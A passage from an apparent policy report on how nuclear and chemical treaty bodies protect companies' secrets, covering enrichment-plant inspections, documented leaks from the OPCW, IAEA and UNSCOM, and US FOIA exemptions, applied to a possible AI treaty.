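Later IAEA guidance for plant designers describes how operators can protect secrets. They can set fixed inspection routes that give a view of the necessary pipes, and put up barriers to hide secret equipment. They may use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a location would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive design documents can stay in a store at the plant under two seals, one belonging to the agency and one to the state, so neither can open the store without the other noticing.

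The number of visits depended on how long cheating would take. An operator would have to rearrange the cascade and run it until it produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of catching this in progress with about four visits a year if it took three months, or about twelve if it took one month. The IAEA gave this same range, four to twelve visits a year, depending on the plant's design.

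These visits were a small part of the work. For an example plant that could produce about 230 tonnes of 3 percent enriched uranium a year, the agency planned 116 inspector-days, of which only 12 were for the cascade hall. The rest were for checking the uranium in areas where there was less to hide.

The treaty model also capped the total. For this type of plant, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is:

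100 + 0.4 × E

E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, effective kilograms are the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the product in the example counts as 230,000 × 0.03² = 207 effective kilograms. The cap is then about 183 days, close to the agency's figure of 180. An operator could therefore estimate in advance the most time inspectors would spend at the plant.

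### Why the owners accepted it

The compromise let inspectors look inside the hall for rearranged pipes, and it spared operators the constant surveillance around the building that a closed hall would have required. The rules were also meant to apply equally to all six technology holders, so a company that let inspectors in could expect its foreign competitors to do the same. This addressed the complaint from the 1960s better than Johnson's offer had.

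Diplomatic pressure also affected the talks. Walker found in government records that the three Urenco countries struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the agency for Almelo. Walker thinks the partnership may have slowed the talks but probably produced a better result than the Netherlands would have negotiated alone.

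The approach is no longer sufficient. The IAEA now says that some plants could make bomb material faster than the original planners assumed, and that the approach has other weaknesses. Since 1996, inspectors have taken environmental samples inside cascade halls to look for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. This sampling is open, unlike the secret sampling that opponents of the chemical treaty feared.

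Some plants also use a "mailbox" system, in which the operator regularly enters its inventory data in a secure store before it knows when inspectors will come. Inspectors then visit at random and compare the entries with what they find. This can achieve the same verification with fewer inspection days, because the operator can't change its figures after learning of the visit.

An AI treaty could copy the fixed routes, sealed documents and pass-or-fail tests used at centrifuge plants, but a few visits a year to look at the equipment would reveal much less than they do there. Rearranging a cascade takes time and means changing pipes that an inspector can see, whereas a developer can switch a cluster from permitted work to a forbidden training run by changing software, with no visible change to the building.

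### How a US company keeps a document out of Vienna

Treaty clauses give rights to states, so a company needs a national procedure to benefit from them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, has one in section 75.13 of its regulations. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, publishes the text as *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

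The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally sends the International Atomic Energy Agency all the safeguards information that companies must submit. A company can ask the NRC not to send a particularly sensitive item if the company customarily keeps that item confidential. The company must make the request when it submits the information, identify the document or the relevant part, and give its full reasons. For instance, a centrifuge company could ask the NRC to withhold one drawing but send the rest of the plant description.

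The NRC then weighs the company's legitimate concerns, including its competitive position, against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets, which could count against a company that makes only a general complaint about leaks.

If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the document will remain readily available to IAEA inspectors and tells the company. The rule doesn't guarantee that this will be the company's own site. The company avoids having a copy in Vienna, but inspectors can still come and read the document.

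A company that also wants to keep the document from the American public has to make a separate request under another rule. Even if that request is granted, the agency may still get the document. A company that files only the request to withhold the document from the public gets no protection under section 75.13 unless it specifically mentions that section.

Where the US safeguards agreements allow it, the NRC can also decide, on its own initiative or at a licensee's request, that certain information will neither be sent to the agency nor made available for inspectors to examine. This goes well beyond paragraph 8 of the treaty model, under which a German or Japanese company can avoid sending a sensitive design to the agency but must still let inspectors read it.

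## Have treaty bodies kept the secrets they were given?

Confidential information has leaked from the OPCW, the IAEA and the UN inspectors in Iraq. It leaked through staff, member governments, hackers and intelligence services, and in several cases nobody has established exactly how. Most of the known cases involve political or military secrets, so they are weaker evidence of how safe a company's secrets are.

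### Leaks by staff

The OPCW's best-documented breach began with a dispute among its inspectors. On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force.

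In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed the attack, published an internal OPCW document on its website. Ian Henderson, the inspector who wrote the document, thought two gas cylinders had more probably been placed at the scene by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the inquiry that followed. The Deputy Director-General led it, with investigators from outside the organisation. Between July 2019 and February 2020, they interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. They did not assess whether Henderson was right about the cylinders, which the OPCW confirmed after the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic asked in its *Note Verbal* (2020) why the inquiry had ignored the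 content of the leaked documents.

The report blames two men, whom it calls Inspector A and Inspector B. Al-Bab's *Questions of Confidentiality*, part of an online book critical of both men, identifies them as Henderson and Brendan Whelan, who was the main author of the mission's first draft report.

According to the investigators, Henderson asked university professors to help with his study although the head of the mission had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained documents and images that the OPCW classed as Highly Protected, its most secret category. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A senior official had given him written permission to work with a university, but the investigators concluded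 that he had misled the official.

Whelan left the OPCW at the end of August 2018, six months before the final report. The investigators found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information with OPCW staff, including some who had no need to know it.

The investigators could not establish who sent the document to the website. Neither man cooperated with the inquiry on the OPCW's terms, and Henderson refused to say whom he had shown his assessment to. The OPCW records who opens a confidential file, but those records are little help once someone has copied the file to a private drive. A company whose secret leaked in the same way might never learn who gave it to a competitor, even if it learned who had been careless with it.

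The OPCW censured both men and barred Whelan from working there again. He challenged the decision at the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, and won in late 2025. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that the tribunal found the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him 20,000 euros, far less than the 350,000 he had initially sought. A newsletter by Almassian, who sympathises with Whelan, adds that the judges set aside disciplinary decisions from 2020 and 2022 because the OPCW had not properly told him the charges before punishing him.

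According to both accounts, the tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma. It ruled on procedural grounds, so the ruling does not show that Whelan kept the OPCW's secrets either. But it left the organisation without a valid penalty more than five years after its report, which will do little to deter other employees from disclosing secrets.

Whelan (2026) presents the affair as an attempt to silence him. He says the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, in March 2019 asking for a meeting, but the eventual reply addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. Arias told member states that the two inspectors "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The OPCW also pointed out that Whelan had agreed in writing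 to the interim report and had not seen most of the evidence collected after he left.

Whoever was right about the chemistry, neither man seems to have acted for money, so checks for bribery or foreign recruitment would probably not have stopped them. An AI treaty body would face the same problem if an inspector believed that colleagues were ignoring a dangerous model. The inspector might publish the evidence, and with it the developer's secrets. Letting staff raise such objections in confidence with an independent official would make this less likely, unless they expected to be ignored.

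The OPCW's own remedies were mostly about rules. It introduced compulsory confidentiality training for all staff, and they must also confirm every year that they understand their duties. It also began comparing its policy with those of six other international organisations.

IAEA staff seem to have caused less trouble, at least in the agency's early decades. In 1991 Greco described the cases of alleged misconduct as few and not very significant. Greco wrote this before the agency's long dispute with Iran, which has produced much more serious accusations.

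### Leaks by member governments

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England. Britain blamed Russia, and the OPCW sent samples to several laboratories, including one at Spiez in Switzerland. On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read publicly from the Spiez laboratory's confidential report, which mentioned traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. Lavrov suggested that BZ, rather than the Russian-designed nerve agent Novichok, had poisoned the Skripals.

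The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample, which it had sent to check that the laboratories were working properly. Russia had obtained the report secretly, according to Al-Bab, though how it did so is not public.

Lavrov's statement exposed a confidential OPCW report, and the organisation then had to reveal part of its quality control to correct the false impression. Similarly, if a government quoted one figure from a developer's declaration out of context, the developer could have to choose between accepting a misleading story about its model and publishing more secrets to refute it.

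Russia may also have seen Henderson's assessment early. It sent the OPCW a letter about Douma on 26 April 2019, 17 days before the assessment appeared online. Al-Bab found sentences in the two texts with the same structure and nearly the same wording. The similarities suggest that Russia had a copy, but do not prove it or show who supplied one. Russia later asked for its criticism to become an official document, and the OPCW then had to publish a detailed reply.

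The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran routinely leak. They go to member governments under restricted distribution, and news agencies usually quote them the same day. The reports give the size of Iran's uranium stocks and the number and type of its centrifuges, which a commercial enrichment company might well consider confidential. Iran has complained about the leaks for years, but finding their source is nearly impossible because so many governments receive each report.

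The leak of Iraq's weapons declaration comes closest to the kind that companies fear. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members of the Security Council received the full text, while the ten elected members received a much shorter version without the names of the foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. Within days the Berlin newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* published many of the names, including those of dozens of German firms.

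The newspaper did not name its source, which could have been a government, a UN official or Iraq itself. The names embarrassed the companies and revealed past business, but a competitor could not learn from them how to make anything. Still, the UN had removed exactly the information the companies wanted to hide, and removing it protected them only as long as everyone with the full version kept it secret.

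### Hackers

The day before Lavrov spoke, Dutch military intelligence stopped a Russian attempt to break into the OPCW's computers. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* attributes the attempt to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and says British services helped stop it. Four men had arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April, set up a car full of electronic equipment at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, and tried to get into its Wi-Fi network from there. The OPCW was then working to identify the substance used in the Skripal attack, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Authorities Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog*.

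The Netherlands expelled the four men and later published their names and photographs of their equipment. Russia's foreign ministry denied the allegations, according to a CBS News report quoted by Joe.My.God. (2018), but the physical evidence makes the denial hard to believe. Arias said it was not the first time someone had targeted the organisation, so the lack of other public cases does not mean there were no other attempts.

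Lavrov had the Spiez report, or at least its contents, by the next day. The Dutch had stopped the operation in the car park, so Russia probably got the information some other way. When laboratories and governments hold copies of the same information, they need protection as well as the headquarters.

Hackers got into an IAEA computer in 2012. A group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency, and demanded an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA confirmed the theft. It said that the details came from an old server it had already shut down and that the hackers had not obtained confidential safeguards information, though nobody outside the agency could easily check these claims.

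### Intelligence services

The most damaging case involved the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA looked for nuclear ones. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and supplied much of its intelligence. When Iraq hid weapons and documents, UNSCOM began to intercept Iraqi communications to find them, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence services.

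In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden equipment in the commission's remote camera system and had listened to Iraqi military communications for years without telling the commission's leaders.

Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, denied that it had spied for any country. US officials admitted helping with the eavesdropping but said its purpose was to find banned weapons. These statements do not fully contradict the newspaper reports, because Butler could not have known about equipment that the Americans had hidden from him. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections to collect information outside the commission's mandate, including Saddam Hussein's location.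 Scott Ritter, an American who led many inspections, made similar accusations. Much of the detail remains secret, but the testimony of senior insiders makes this case much stronger than an accusation by Iraq alone.

It probably also caused the commission to end sooner. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies and now had evidence. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. An AI treaty body would be tempted to borrow staff too, because few people understand frontier training and most of them work for developers or governments. If it borrowed from either, rivals would have good reason to question the inspectors' loyalties.

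Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA. After a bomb killed the nuclear scientist Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in Tehran in January 2012, Iranian diplomats pointed out that he had recently met the agency's inspectors. In June 2025 Iranian media published documents that they said came from a large collection of stolen Israeli files and showed that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian scientists. Israel attacked Iran the next day and killed several leading scientists.

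The agency has rejected the accusations, and nobody independent has shown that the published documents are genuine. Israel also had other sources. In 2007 the Security Council named two senior nuclear scientists, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in a public sanctions list. Abbasi-Davani survived a bomb attack in 2010, and Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in 2020. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA may still have leaked information, but Israel could have found many of the names without its help.

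A treaty body can lose access because a state believes it has leaked secrets, even if it has not. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025, after the Israeli and American attacks, and its officials cited the alleged leaks among their reasons, although the leaks had not been proven.

There is better evidence that Iran obtained secrets from the IAEA. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian officials had acquired confidential agency documents between about 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. The report relied on papers from the stolen archive, so some doubt was reasonable, and Iran's foreign minister dismissed it as an Israeli lie. But in June 2025 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had clearly established that Iran had possessed its documents.

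How Iran got the inspectors' documents is still not public. Iran was trying to find out what the inspectors suspected, rather than to obtain another country's nuclear technology. A developer that had broken an AI treaty, or a government protecting that developer, would have the same reason to steal the treaty body's internal assessments. Rules that protect only what states declare would not cover those assessments.

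### What the record shows about trade secrets

| Case | Route | Business information exposed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douma assessment, 2018–19 | OPCW staff | None known | Strong on mishandling; source of the publication unknown |
| Spiez laboratory report, 2018 | Member government | None known | Lavrov quoted it in public |
| Attack on OPCW computers, 2018 | Hackers working for a state | None known; the Dutch stopped it | Strong, although Russia denies it |
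| Contact details of experts, 2012 | Hackers | None known | The IAEA confirmed it |
| IAEA reports on Iran | Probably member governments | Stocks and equipment of a state-run industry | News agencies quote them regularly |
| Iraq's declaration, 2002 | Unknown | Names of suppliers | A newspaper printed them |
| Eavesdropping in Iraq, 1990s | Intelligence services | None known | Senior insiders support the main claim |
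| Names of Iranian scientists | Allegedly from the IAEA to Israel | None known | Unproven |
| IAEA documents in Iran | Unknown | None known | The IAEA confirmed it |

No company is publicly known to have lost a formula, design or manufacturing process in any of these cases. This is mildly reassuring, but weak evidence that treaty bodies have kept such secrets safe.

People who steal trade secrets have good reason to keep quiet. Most of the cases in the table became known because someone wanted publicity: Lavrov wanted to clear Russia, Henderson's supporters wanted to discredit a report, and Iran wanted to discredit the IAEA. A competitor that has bought a description of a catalyst will use it without telling anyone. Even if the owner notices a similar product, the leak could have come from an employee, a supplier or the company's own government, all of which had the information before the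 treaty body did.

Governments also keep quiet about spying on treaty bodies. The Dutch announced the 2018 attack only on 4 October, almost six months after stopping it. According to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018), the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, said, "Normally we don't reveal this type of counter-intelligence operation." A state that discovers a leak may stay silent to keep watching the spy, to avoid a quarrel with an ally, or to avoid telling its own companies that their declarations were unsafe.

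The OPCW's procedures reveal only some breaches, because a breach gets into the official reports only after someone has noticed it. The Director-General's yearly report on confidentiality summarizes each investigation, and the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) shows that member states considered the report for 2024 at their annual meeting. The public briefing on the Douma leaks went beyond what the rules required.

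If one theft in twenty ever became public, the chance that none of ten independent thefts was public would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With fifty thefts, it would fall to about 8 percent. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a clean public record makes it unlikely that companies lost secrets through a treaty body every few months. An occasional loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

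There are also reasons to think such thefts have been rare. Much of the OPCW's information about industry, such as plant locations and broad production ranges, has modest value, and bribing a company's employee is usually easier than stealing from a treaty body. Companies that suspected a leak could have pressed their governments to complain, since the chemical industry still sends representatives to the OPCW's meetings.

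These reasons would not all apply to AI. A store of training code or checkpoints would contain the product itself, and states would want it as much as companies would. For such a store, the record of political and military secrets is a better guide to the risk than the lack of known trade secret cases. When governments badly wanted something from a treaty body, they sent officers to the hotel next door, hid equipment in its cameras or obtained its internal papers, and some succeeded.

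### A stronger attacker

For its 2018 attack, Russia sent four men and a car full of equipment to The Hague. A similar attack may soon need far fewer people. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network was well secured, but nobody was actively defending it, and a mistake gave the models some extra access at the start.

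At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000, which an intelligence service or a company that spends billions on chips could easily afford. An attacker could also try the treaty body, its laboratories and every National Authority at once, and would need to succeed only at the weakest of them. Many of these offices have small budgets and few security specialists. The strongest attack tools would belong to the developers whose declarations the treaty body held, and to the governments that could compel those developers to help.

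Treaty bodies are improving their defences. The OPCW (2025) reports that in 2024 it moved critical data to Citadel, a new network on its own premises. The OPCW can also use AI to look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. But it planned Citadel before AI systems could do what the institute has now reported, and an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defender has not found and repaired.

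Better software would also have done little about Henderson's USB drive or Lavrov's copy of the laboratory report. A treaty body that collected every developer's code and checkpoints in one place would have to guard against these older dangers as well as the new one, and a single failure could expose the whole industry. The case for leaving the most valuable files with the developer, under seal, is therefore stronger for AI than it was for chemical plants, provided the developer protects them better than the treaty body could.

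## Can freedom-of-information requests reach declared data?

National freedom-of-information laws do not apply to international organisations, so nobody can use them to get a company's declaration from the OPCW or the IAEA. But the National Authority is an ordinary government office, and it keeps a copy of what it sends to the treaty body. A competitor can request that copy legally and cheaply.

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone, including a foreign company, request a federal agency's records. The agency must release a record unless one of nine exemptions covers it. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then prove that an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers business secrets in general, while Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. A company is usually safer under Exemption 3, because nobody has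 to prove how the company treats the information.

### How courts decide whether business information is confidential

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and a much wider category of commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a chapter of its FOIA guide, collects the court decisions on both. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined a trade secret narrowly as a secret and valuable plan, formula, process or device for making a product. Judges have accepted drug formulas, aircraft blueprints and the amount of menthol in each brand of cigarette. They rejected the features of an airbag because these describe the finished product, not how to make it. Training code would probably qualify as a trade secret. Total training compute might not, because it shows the size of the effort but not the method. In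 that case, a developer would have to argue that the figure is privileged or confidential commercial information.

For 45 years, most disputes over whether commercial information was confidential were about harm. In *National Parks* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that such information was confidential only if releasing it was likely to make similar information harder for the government to obtain in future, or to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. In 1992 the same court limited this test to information that companies had to provide. Information provided voluntarily was confidential if the company did not normally make it public. A treaty declaration is compulsory, so a chemical company would usually have had to show substantial harm, which helps explain why the industry wanted its own exemption.

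The Supreme Court ended the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop received from the national food-stamp programme every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. At trial, its witnesses testified that retail chains use estimates of rivals' sales to decide where to open shops, and that real figures would make those estimates much better. The trial judge agreed that release could do some harm but was not convinced that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the figures.

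The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Gorsuch wrote that in 1966 "confidential" meant private or secret, and that the lower courts had invented the requirement of substantial harm. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary, since the shops had one. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required some harm. He feared that companies and agencies would keep information secret out of "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

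The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* advises agencies to check for an assurance of confidentiality anyway. An agency can give one through a regulation, a notice on its website, or a long practice of keeping similar records secret. If the agency announces that it will publish what companies send, the information normally loses its protection. The wording of a form for collecting AI declarations could therefore strengthen or destroy the developers' claim to protection.

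### The gaps that remain

A company no longer has to prove substantial harm, but Congress had already added a milder requirement in 2016. Under it, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Courts disagreed about what this meant for business secrets. A federal court in California thought the protected interest was confidentiality itself, which any release would harm. Under that reading, the requirement would have almost no effect.

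The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked the Food and Drug Administration for the trial reports that the company Sarepta submitted to get its muscular dystrophy drug approved. The agency gave him about 45,000 pages, with some passages removed. The court held that to withhold information, an agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests beyond the loss of secrecy. Sarepta and the agency had shown such harm, so the passages stayed secret.

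A requester can also argue that the information is not "commercial". In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had not justified withholding the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions. The government had argued that the suppliers could lose business if they were named, but the court held that this was not enough because the information itself must concern trade or profit.

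The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025) went further. Journalists had requested reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job type, sex and race. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected. One objector, the security company Allied Universal, sells hours of guarding, so a rival could estimate its capacity from the number of guards. The court replied that the company's sales also depended on wages, schedules and other costs that the reports did not contain, and that several years of reports did not make the connection any more direct. The ruling became final on 29 December 2025, according to Jackson Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In* (2026), although the parties still had other issues before the trial court.

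This ruling is awkward for AI developers because many fields in a declaration are revealing mainly when combined. Like the number of guards, the number of chips in a cluster reveals little about sales by itself. A developer could answer that chips and compute are its main production costs, and courts have long treated inventories as commercial. It would probably win that argument for training compute, but the outcome is much less certain for a count of researchers or the start date of a run.

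Exemption 4 also requires that the information be "obtained from a person". "Person" includes companies, state governments and foreign agencies but not the federal government. In 1969 a court refused to apply the exemption to the government's own tests of hearing aids, because only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. In 2004 another court applied it to inspectors' notes on the size, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins. If US officials tested a declared model themselves, a requester would cite the hearing-aid case to get the results released, and the developer would cite the raisin case to keep them secret.

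### Why a dedicated statute is safer

Under Exemption 3, an agency can withhold information if another federal statute requires it to, sets criteria for withholding, or names particular types of information to withhold. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 3*, a statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite the exemption. The Government Accountability Office's *Freedom of Information Act* (2021) reports that agencies used 256 statutes under Exemption 3 a total of more than 525,000 times in the ten fiscal years to 2019.

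Careless drafting can leave data outside such a statute's protection. In the *Argus Leader* case, the Department of Agriculture first relied on a statute that protects information from shops applying to join the food-stamp programme. An appeals court found in 2014 that the statute did not cover the payments the shops later received. The department then had to rely on Exemption 4, and the case lasted another five years.

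For the chemical industry, a 1998 statute (22 U.S.C. § 6744) bars agencies from releasing confidential business information under FOIA if they acquired it under the Chemical Weapons Convention or its implementing law. The bar applies whether the company reported the information or inspectors found it. A current or former federal employee who deliberately discloses such information, knowing that the law prohibits it, can go to prison for up to five years and lose property to the government. The statute also applies to OPCW staff, although their immunity would normally prevent a prosecution.

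The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that collects the declarations, defines the protected information in part 718 of its regulations. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* lists these categories:

- financial, sales, marketing and pricing data, except shipment data
- research, patent and personnel data
- records kept for environmental or workplace safety rules
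- records of people and vehicles entering or leaving the site
- chemical structures, plant designs, processes and operating methods
- anything that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes
- sales, shipments and uses of a chemical
- other trade secrets obtained from an American or through the US government

The 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the earlier example are a quantity of a chemical, so the section covers them. The company does not need to prove that it keeps the figure private or that a competitor would profit from it. On the forms for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, BIS has marked in advance which fields are confidential, so a company can't lose protection for those fields by forgetting to ask.

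For other fields, the company has to identify the information in a covering letter and explain how its release would harm the company. The form for chemicals outside the schedules has no marked fields, so a specialty firm like Dixie Chemical would have to write such a letter, although the form asks for so little that the firm may have nothing to protect. Section 6744 does not cover advance notices of imports and exports of Schedule 1 chemicals, so their protection depends on other laws.

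The regulation treats section 6744 as a valid Exemption 3 statute, which is probably right because the section names particular types of information. But the section does not appear in the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), which lists statutes that courts have accepted. The list leaves out statutes that no court has considered as well as those that courts have rejected, so the section may be missing only because no court has considered it.

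The July 2026 list includes four treaties on criminal cases, with South Korea, Switzerland, Denmark and Australia. Courts have let the government withhold evidence received under these treaties because each had a confidentiality clause. An AI treaty with such a clause might give some protection even if Congress passed no separate law. However, all four treaties date from before 2009, so they do not show whether a new treaty would have to cite Exemption 3. Developers would be wise to ask for a statute that cites it.

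### The exceptions in section 6744

Subsection (b) requires the government to share confidential business information in three situations. The government must give the OPCW and other States Parties what the Convention requires. It must give information to a congressional committee with the relevant powers if the chairman or the senior minority member asks in writing. It must also share information with other federal agencies to enforce this law "or any other law", and disclose it in legal proceedings where it is relevant, preserving secrecy as far as practicable.

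Under the exception for Congress, a single opposition senator could obtain a declaration without a vote. Members of Congress and their staff may not disclose it unless another law allows them to, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a debate. Under the enforcement exception, officials investigating a developer for a breach of competition or consumer law could also receive figures it declared for a treaty. Developers might accept this in investigations of serious crimes, but they would have a strong reason to declare as little as possible.

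Subsection (c) is broader. The government must release any information whose disclosure it finds to be in the national interest, and can choose the form of release. According to BIS, the State Department, as the US National Authority, decides case by case after consulting the other agencies involved. It normally has to give the company 30 days' notice. If the company objects, the agency must hold a hearing, and the State Department must announce its decision at least 10 days before the planned release. The government can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires it, and the company may then find out too late to go to court.

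The rule for nuclear declarations is much shorter. The U.S. Code's *Protection of confidentiality of information* (2021) exempts from FOIA everything the government acquires under the Additional Protocol. The 2006 provision has no list of categories and no national-interest exception, so a company doesn't have to show that a building plan is commercial, and a journalist cannot get even the harmless parts of the file through FOIA. But the provision adds no criminal penalty and no right to notice or a hearing. It also covers only the Additional Protocol. Reports under the older US safeguards agreement need another exemption, so the NRC has a separate procedure for withholding them from the public.

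### How a company can block a release

A company that expects an agency to release its secrets can try to block the release with a reverse-FOIA suit. The carmaker Chrysler brought one in the 1970s to stop the government from releasing reports on its workforce. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Chrysler therefore could not sue under FOIA, but it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, if the release would break some other law.

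The law that bars disclosure is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency normally can't release such information voluntarily. Section 6744 gives a chemical company a more direct argument against disclosure.

The judge normally considers only the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, so a company has to explain its objections fully when the agency first asks for them. Since 1987, an executive order has required agencies to notify companies before releasing potentially confidential information. Small firms may miss the deadline or send a vague reply, while a frontier developer can afford a lawyer to watch for every notice.

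The company may also have to continue a case that the government has lost. When the trial court ordered the Department of Agriculture to release the food-stamp figures, the department decided not to appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, joined the case and took it to the Supreme Court. Otherwise, the newspaper would have received the figures.

### A request for one compute figure

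Suppose an AI treaty is in force and a developer has declared a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the Commerce Department. A competitor's law firm requests the figure.

Without a dedicated statute, the department notifies the developer and asks for its views. The developer has to show that it keeps the figure private. This is easy if only a few employees know it, but hard if an executive has mentioned it in an interview. The law firm may also point out that other companies publish their training compute. Meta, for example, reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. This weakens the argument that the industry customarily keeps training compute secret, though it doesn't make this developer's figure public.

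The department then checks whether the figure is commercial, whether the department promised to keep it private, and whether releasing it would foreseeably harm the developer. The harm is obvious if the model is not yet on sale, but harder to argue two years later. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a figure that was a record when declared would by then be about one twenty-fifth of the current record. The developer could probably keep the figure private if the request came soon after the run, but might not if it came later.

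Suppose Congress has passed a statute modelled on section 6744 that names training compute and cites Exemption 3. To withhold a compute figure, the department then only has to check that it came from a declaration and that nobody has found its release to be in the national interest. The foreseeable-harm rule doesn't apply, because another law prohibits release.

| Question | Exemption 4 alone | Dedicated statute |
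|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show? | It keeps the figure private | Nothing, if the statute names the field |
| Does the figure have to be commercial? | Yes | Not if the statute names it |
| Does harm matter? | Yes, and it is harder to show as the figure ages | No |
| Can the government still release it? | Normally not while Exemption 4 applies | Yes, in the national interest |
| Does the developer get a hearing? | Usually only a chance to object in writing | Yes, unless the government has a security or law-enforcement reason to skip the notice |

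The United States came close to collecting such figures without a treaty. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring developers to report large training runs under the Defense Production Act, which had its own confidentiality clause. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025.

In 2026 federal judges still gave companies considerable protection under Exemption 4. In August a district court let the Department of Agriculture withhold parts of two documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for a "climate-friendly" beef label, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The court accepted that competitors could benefit from Tyson's accounting method and production plan. So AI developers might often win without a special statute, but each would have to win separately for each type of information.

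### Britain and the European Union

British law protects chemical declarations in a similar way to US law. Section 32 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to disclose information obtained under the Act or the Convention about a particular business, as long as the business is still operating. There are exceptions for the business's consent, the purposes of the Convention, criminal investigations, public emergencies and national security. Under section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority does not have to release information if another law prohibits its release. This exemption is absolute, so officials do not weigh it against the public interest.

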